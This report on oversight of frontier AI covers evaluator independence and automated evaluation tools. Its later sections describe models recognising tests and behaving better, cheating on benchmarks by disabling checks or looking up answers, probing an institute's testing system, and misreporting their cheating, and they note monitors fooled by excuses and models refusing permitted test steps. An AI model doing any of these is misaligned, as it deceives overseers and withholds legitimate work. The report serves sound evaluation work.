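Agreement between overseers is weaker evidence when their tests come from the same supplier. If the EU and the United States both find that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, and SecureBio designed both tests, a mistake in SecureBio's threat model could make both findings wrong. Each should therefore commission at least some tests from a supplier the other doesn't use, and say who supplied the tests behind each finding.

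Outside evaluators can also have divided loyalties. An evaluator that advises the AI Office on Anthropic's models needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its desks at the company, so even an honest evaluator may hesitate to recommend a fine. The AI Office can reduce this conflict by asking the evaluator for facts, such as test results and known weaknesses in a method, and leaving enforcement recommendations to the office's own staff.

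The EU Scientific Panel bars its members from working for AI providers, but the ban doesn't cover work for outside evaluators. Someone employed by an evaluator might sit on the panel and vote on an alert about a company that gives their colleagues access. The AI Act requires every member to declare their interests publicly, which could reveal this conflict. A useful declaration would name both the member's employer and the companies that give that employer access, computing or money. Members could then stay out of votes on those companies while still answering other members' technical questions.

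Banning all outside evaluators who work with AI companies from serving on oversight bodies would exclude too much expertise, because they are among the few people outside those companies who know the newest models at first hand.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its METR team to resident bank examiners, who work for long periods inside the banks they supervise. Their working conditions are more alike than their powers. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can only recommend changes, while bank examiners enter under a statute and report to a regulator that can give orders.

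Older inspection systems have also faced the risk that inspectors who spend years among the staff they inspect will begin to share the staff's point of view. The table lists the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it applies | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | US banks with assets above $500 billion | Federal examiners remain on site |
| More than one inspector | US nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors at each plant |
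| Rotation | US nuclear plants | Inspectors move to another site after at most seven years |
| Cooling-off period | US banks | Certain senior examiners can't take paid work from a bank they examined for one year |
| Cooling-off period | US company audits | Senior audit staff can't take a senior financial post at a client for one year |
| Disclosure | US company audits | Audit firms must describe relationships that might affect their independence, and update this every year |

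The way regulators pay these inspectors also protects them. Banks and nuclear operators cover much of the cost of supervision through fees, but they pay the regulator under set rules, so a bank can't withhold money because an examiner wrote something unflattering. Frontier developers could pay for embedded assessors in the same way.

Rotating inspectors is more disruptive at an AI company than at a nuclear power station. A reactor changes slowly, so a new inspector can rely on much of what the last one wrote, whereas an AI developer's systems change all the time. If an assessor needs a month to learn them, that month takes up a quarter of Apollo's four-month pilot but only a twelfth of a one-year posting. With two inspectors at each site, an evaluator can replace one while the other stays to explain how things work. For evaluators with too few people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest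 that the evaluator's other staff, who don't work inside the company, regularly review the embedded team's findings.

A one-year cooling-off period protects a developer's secrets from competitors better than it deters assessors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Many technical secrets in AI will have lost much of their value after a year, but salaries at AI companies are high enough to be worth the wait. A longer ban would be a stronger deterrent but would also discourage specialists from becoming assessors. The evaluator could instead require staff to report any job offer at once and take whoever received it off that company's assessment the same day, which would close one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

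## Automated evaluation

Automated evaluation uses software, often another AI model, to do part of the work of testing a model. Once a test exists, a small team can repeat it on each new model for little more than the cost of computing.

Software can take over running tests, writing new ones, grading answers, and reading transcripts, which are the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Running tests requires almost no judgment, but the other three tasks require a good deal, so people have to check how well the software does them.

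### Running tests

The British and American institutes both run evaluations with Inspect, an open-source program from UK AISI. An evaluator chooses the tasks, the model, the tools the model may use and a limit on computing power. Inspect sends each task to the model, returns the results of any commands the model issues, handles errors, scores the outcome and saves a log.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical evaluation run, which used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. The model tried each challenge ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. For each attempt, it had an isolated Linux computer and up to 2.5 million tokens, and it passed if it submitted the right flag.

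Checking a flag takes no judgment, so there is no human opinion to compare the computer's result with. The score can still mislead. In this case it was surprisingly low, and when the researchers read some of the logs, they found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous". An official who saw only the score would have underestimated what the model could do.

### Writing tests

Tests of how a model behaves take a long time to develop and can soon become obsolete, as Anthropic noted when it released Bloom. Bloom is the second of its two tools for speeding up this work, after Petri, which it released in October 2025.

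With Anthropic's Petri, a person writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions with two auditors, which gave 362 conversations per model. Three judges scored each conversation, for a total of 1,086 scores per model.

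Bloom needs even less writing. Its current version, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes, works in four steps:

1. A person describes a behaviour in plain language and sets the number of scenarios.
2. A model analyses the description, then writes the scenarios and a ten-point scoring guide.
3. An auditor model holds a conversation with the tested model in each scenario.
4. A judge model scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. It also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the tested model seemed to recognise a test.

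The person can also ask for variations, such as the same request from a user who sounds desperate. Five scenarios plus two variations of each make 15 tests.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlate strongly with hand-made labels and reliably separate ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. This is encouraging, but the people who built the tool also supplied the labels. In an earlier study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), paid workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels on questions that models had written.

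According to Anthropic, UK AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. It is a problem for a government to judge Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own tool. The company partly addressed this in May 2026 by handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Sean Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

These tools are much better at writing tests of behaviour than tests of hard technical ability. Because the auditor invents the tool results, Petri can show that a model would try to steal a file, but not that it could break into a real network. To test that, someone still has to build the network, as UK AISI's staff did for Zero Energy.

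### Grading answers

A few lines of code can grade answers that have only one correct form. For free text, evaluators usually have another model grade the answers using a scoring guide. How well the model grades depends on the task.

*VisualNeedle* (2026) is a benchmark in which models search crowded images for details, and every question has a reference answer. Three human reviewers checked 1,800 graded responses and agreed with the automated grade on 1,736 of them. They also looked for signs that a grading model favoured its own answers. Agreement on the runs where a model graded itself was 97% and 98%, no lower than on the others.

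Long tasks are harder to grade. *iOSWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone, and four people graded 128 of the runs by hand. An automated grader that assessed each run as a whole came close to their scores. A second automated grader assessed each screenshot separately and did worse, mainly because it counted a requirement as met if any screenshot showed evidence of it. It therefore tended to credit agents that had completed only part of the task.

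### Reading transcripts

UK AISI took far longer to analyse and publish the Zero Energy results than to run the tests, so speeding up the analysis could reduce lag more than speeding up the tests. There are also too many transcripts for people to read unaided. In 2025 the institute studied 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

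The American centre, then called CAISI, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating and described it in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three different reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that test, and background such as the intended solution. Each reports any suspected cheating with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. The centre counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

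Dubois and colleagues built a similar detector for refusals with Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing transcripts. They first searched for words such as "sorry", but models refuse in too many ways for that to work. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and asked a model to sort the transcripts. In early trials the model sometimes continued the hacking task in a transcript instead of grading it, so they rewrote the instructions. They then compared the model's labels with a researcher's on 400 samples. The paper names GPT-5 as the detector but attributes the result to Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model produced it.

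Transect, UK AISI's newest tool in this area, leaves the final judgment to a person. AISI says it released the tool in October 2026 to help evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

The table shows the agreement between software and people. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

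| What the software judged | Source | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a reference answer | *VisualNeedle* | 1,800 responses | 96.4%; kappa 0.93 |
| Phone tasks, whole run | *iOSWorld* | 128 runs | Correlation 0.86 |
| Phone tasks, one screenshot at a time | *iOSWorld* | 128 runs | Kappa 0.51–0.61 |
| Refusals during cyber tasks | Dubois and colleagues | 400 samples | 99.0% |

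### When violations are rare

High agreement is less reassuring when the behaviour that matters is rare. Suppose an institute has 10,000 transcripts, and a model broke the rules in 10 of them, for instance by attacking a computer outside the test. The grader catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts.

violations found = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

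share of flags that are right = 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

This grader gives the right answer on 99% of transcripts, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% of them but would catch no violations. Evaluators should therefore report the share of real violations the grader catches and the share of violation-free transcripts it flags, rather than a single accuracy figure.

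The same grader does much better when violations are common:

| Real violations in 10,000 transcripts | Found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

Even in the first row, the grader saves a lot of work. If a person needs 20 minutes per transcript, reading the 109 flagged ones takes about 36 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take more than 3,300. But someone still has to read the 109, because an institute that published the grader's raw count would report about eleven times as many violations as occurred.

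The tenth violation is still among the 9,891 transcripts that the grader passed. Someone who read 300 of them at random would have a 3% chance of finding it. Such spot checks can expose a grader that misses many violations, but they are nearly useless for finding a single rare one. If all 300 are clean, up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or almost a hundred, could still contain a violation.

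A better way to measure what a grader misses is to give it transcripts known to contain violations. The test set has to be fairly large. If the grader catches 9 of 10 known cases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. When there are too few real cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest searching more transcripts broadly and sorting the results by hand, or adding artificial examples.

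### Saturated and leaked tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. If one model scores 95% on a 200-question test and another scores 97%, they differ by four questions, which could easily be luck. An institute can fully automate such a test and run it on every new model, and still learn almost nothing about which is stronger.

Leakage is harder to spot. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. Outside evaluators can seldom measure how much this raises a score, because they rarely see the training data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government testing bodies, recommends the usual remedy, which is to keep questions or answers private.

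Outsiders can't check a private test's questions for mistakes, and an evaluator who runs the test on a developer's computers has to show the developer the questions. An institute could reserve some questions for major releases and compare scores on its private and public questions. If a model does far better on public questions of the same difficulty, leakage is a likely reason.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators publish a test's purpose and method in full but withhold sensitive material, such as cyber or weapons questions. Another option is Bloom, which can write new scenarios for each model. But models tested on different scenarios are harder to compare, so Bloom's users need to publish the exact settings.

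### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, and they may behave better during tests. If they do, the results make them look safer than they are.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to keep models from recognising that they were being tested. It rewrote the seed instructions to make them more believable, and it added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one looks artificial. On Claude models, the new seed instructions alone reduced the rate of recognition by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. A 47.3% reduction would mean that a model that had recognised the test in 20 of 100 conversations would now recognise it in 10 or 11.

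Those figures count only the cases in which the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test. Anthropic expects unstated awareness of testing to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. This drop may not mean the models behaved better, because the researchers found from the transcripts that some models had missed opportunities to misbehave that had become too subtle.

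Small mistakes by test builders can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, researchers discovered only later that error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

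The latest version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with the real instructions and surrounding software a company uses for its product. This should make tests more believable, but a government evaluator can use it only if the company shares those materials.

### Models that cheat

A model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a flaw in the test's implementation to pass without the ability the test should measure. On the American centre's research blog, NIST published minimum rates of cheating, based on what its transcript search had found by late 2025. In 0.3% of Cybench transcripts, the model succeeded by looking up answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, models succeeded by finding a newer version of the code in 0.1% of transcripts and by switching off the checks that would have caught a failure in 0.2%. On the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks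 on known security flaws, models crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw in 4.8% of transcripts.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported on attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It gave five models 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), and every model tried to cheat in some of them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, or about 67 runs. The British figure doesn't show that cheating became more common after the American study, because that study counted only successful attempts.

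The two rates show how much the difficulty of grading varies. At a rate of 14.1%, about 94% of the flags from the grader in the worked example would be right. At 0.1%, which is one of the SWE-bench figures, 8% would be right, as in the case of 10 in 10,000.

Asking a model about its behaviour can't replace a grader. In UK AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked about it, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In the most striking case, UK AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert but did no damage.

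Evaluators can prevent some cheating by models if they cut off internet access where a task doesn't need it and state the rules clearly. To catch other cheating, UK AISI's staff review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, so automation creates some work for people as well as saving some. AISI acknowledges that this review delays results, and that pressure to publish quickly may make thorough checking difficult.

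### Graders that share the flaws of the models they grade

A grading model comes from the same few companies as the models it grades and is trained in similar ways. Dubois and colleagues list several measured biases in such graders, including a preference for longer answers and for answers by the grader itself or by similar models. *Hodoscope*, which introduces a tool to help people review agents' behaviour, describes a more worrying weakness in models that monitor other models for cheating. These monitors often accepted a sophisticated excuse and failed to flag the behaviour, possibly because their training was similar to that of the models they monitored.

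Evaluators can respond by using graders from different developers, as Anthropic did when it had Claude, Gemini and GPT models score the same conversations. How much this helps depends on whether the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose an institute runs two graders like the one in the worked example and counts a violation only if both flag it:

| Two graders whose mistakes are | Violations found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
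|---|---|---|---|
| Completely unrelated | About 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| Identical | 9 | About 100 | 8% |

Real graders fall somewhere between these rows. In *iOSWorld*, most pairs of grading models agreed closely (kappas of 0.74 to 0.90), but GPT-5.4 agreed less with all the others (0.53 to 0.74). A grader that disagrees with the rest may be the worst one, or it may have detected something the others missed, and only a person who reads the disputed transcripts can tell which.

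Graders also go out of date. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to use the newest models as graders, because these follow complex instructions better, and to retest the whole set-up whenever they change the grader. Otherwise a change in the grader may look like a change in the behaviour of the models being tested. An institute that keeps its old transcripts can have the new grader score them too, which makes the old and new results comparable. Retesting once a year would not be often enough for an institute that changes its grader every few months.

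### What software can't bring up to date

Automation mainly updates two of the five kinds of knowledge that go out of date: facts about current models and, while a test still works, the scores on it. It can also help update a third, the tests themselves, by writing new scenarios. Threat models and legal thresholds change only when people revise them.

Nightly standard tests would have shown Kimi K3's high scores soon after its release, but an analyst would still have had to realise that criminals could now avoid developers' monitoring by running such a model themselves. Software can also help estimate whether a model exceeds the AI Act's computing threshold, but the Commission has to decide whether that threshold still covers the right models.

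People also choose what to test. Petri Bloom comes with human-written descriptions of more than 20 behaviours, including flattery, political bias and resistance to being shut down. It can write hundreds of scenarios about any of them, but it can't alert officials to a behaviour missing from the list. NAAIMES adds that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can score easily, even if that is only a rough stand-in for what they want to know. An oversight body that measured its output by the number of tests it ran would make this worse.

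Government testers discussed this problem in December 2025, when CAISI hosted NAAIMES members from nine countries and the EU at a meeting on automated evaluation in San Diego. Researchers and companies also took part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published in February, reports that members agreed evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose before running it, check its quality, for example by analysing transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They also wanted non-specialists to be able to understand the main findings.

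AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* leaves open whether evaluations should be required to start from a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. Such a theory lets officials connect a score to a concrete danger, but some evaluations, such as comparisons of models on public benchmarks, don't try to measure risk. A score that officials will use to judge risk does need such a theory, and someone has to keep the theory current.

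The network's July 2026 guidance came seven months after the San Diego meeting. It deals mainly with existing capability tests that software can grade, and leaves out agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave. It therefore excludes simulated attacks like Zero Energy and behavioural tests like Petri's, though members plan to cover agents next.

France's institute has suggested that evaluators with few resources first settle which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it, and then start with quick tests to see whether a deeper study is worthwhile. Officials would need to ask those questions again for each model generation, even if the software could run the old tests unchanged.

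Automation may also weaken the knowledge that evaluators gain through practice. Staff who read only summaries and flagged passages will find it harder to notice when an automated grader is wrong, because they'll be less familiar with normal model behaviour. An institute could guard against this by having every evaluator read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full each week and grade them before seeing the software's grades. The evaluators' grades would also provide new human labels for the next test of the automated grader.
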